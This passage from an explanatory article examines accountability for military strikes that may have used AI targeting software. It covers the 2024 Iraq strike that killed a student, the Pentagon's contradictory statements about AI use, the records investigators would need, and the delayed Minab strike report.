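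According to The Straits Times' *Hegseth vows to keep fighting from Pentagon, defends Iran war*, Massie promised in November to reintroduce the articles of impeachment, and Democrats, who had just won control of Congress, promised to investigate how Hegseth was running the Pentagon. Hegseth called the impeachment effort a sham. Congressional inquiries are political and may be unfair, but they can examine staffing and deadlines, which a trial of the officer who approved the target might never consider.

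### Records that would let someone trace a strike

All of these forms of accountability depend on someone being able to reconstruct what happened. An earlier strike in Iraq shows that the American military may not be able to determine even whether it used AI.

On the night of 2 February 2024, American aircraft attacked militia sites in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore of Central Command said that machine-learning algorithms had helped narrow down the targets for more than 85 strikes, according to Bloomberg's *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes*. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away. The Pentagon later accepted that it had killed one civilian that night, whom Airwars identified as al-Rawi, and sent his family a letter of condolence.

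When journalists asked whether AI had caused the mistake, a Central Command spokesperson said a comprehensive investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those Moore had described. Both statements appear in Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026).

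Airwars calls the statements apparently contradictory. They could both be true if the investigators found no mention of AI because nobody had recorded its use. In that case, the family can't learn from the finding of "no indication" whether AI was used. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and found that none covered the technology used to choose the target. Moore's remark doesn't settle the matter either, because an algorithm that helped narrow down a set of targets may have played no part in targeting that particular car.

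Al-Rawi's brother Anmar said the family had received no compensation from the American military. "There has to be some sort of recognition and apology," he told Airwars. The letter did not explain the circumstances of the strike or say whether anyone would be held to account.

Labelling machine-made intelligence is not technically difficult. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs part of Maven, has already created a standard notice for products that AI generates, according to Airwars. The notice would have to stay attached to the information when staff copy it into a target file. An investigator would also need other records:

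| Record | What an investigator could establish |
|---|---|
| Origin and date of each item in the target file, with analysts' later corrections | Whether anyone knew the file was wrong, and why the correction didn't reach it |
| Version and settings of the software, and its output at the time | Whether it proposed the target, changed its rank or only displayed it |
| Test results, and the supplier's statements about what the software checks | What users had reason to expect from it |
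| Orders about the number of targets, the deadline and the staff for reviews | Whether senior people had made a proper check impossible |

The military would have to save the software's output at the time of the decision, because running the same image through it a year later may give a different answer if developers have updated the model. Investigators can question an analyst about what she remembers, although her memory may have changed too. With a program, they may have only the log.

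Such records could help an officer. If Elish is right that blame tends to fall on the nearest operator, a log showing that the officer had 40 seconds and a ten-year-old image would help shift blame to whoever arranged the work that way. The records could also show that she ignored a program's warning.

Armed forces have reasons to keep some of this secret, since a target file can reveal sources and a threshold can help an enemy hide. Those reasons justify showing the records to cleared investigators rather than publishing them all, but they don't justify failing to keep records. Who investigates also matters. Central Command appointed a general from outside the command to examine the Minab strike, which is better than investigating itself directly, but it still ordered the inquiry into its own strike.

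The Pentagon's inspector general reviewed the department's civilian-harm work in May 2026. Such a review can expose missing staff and weak procedures, but it can't replace a published account of a particular strike.

Officials told reporters in September that the Minab investigation had been nearly complete for several months. In October, Hegseth's advisers told Pentagon staff they intended to hold the report until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon isn't known to have released it since.

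Congress has been considering ways to force the report's release. A provision in the House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give it to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. In October a Pentagon official said the investigation was ongoing. As long as the Pentagon maintains that, the 30 days would not begin.
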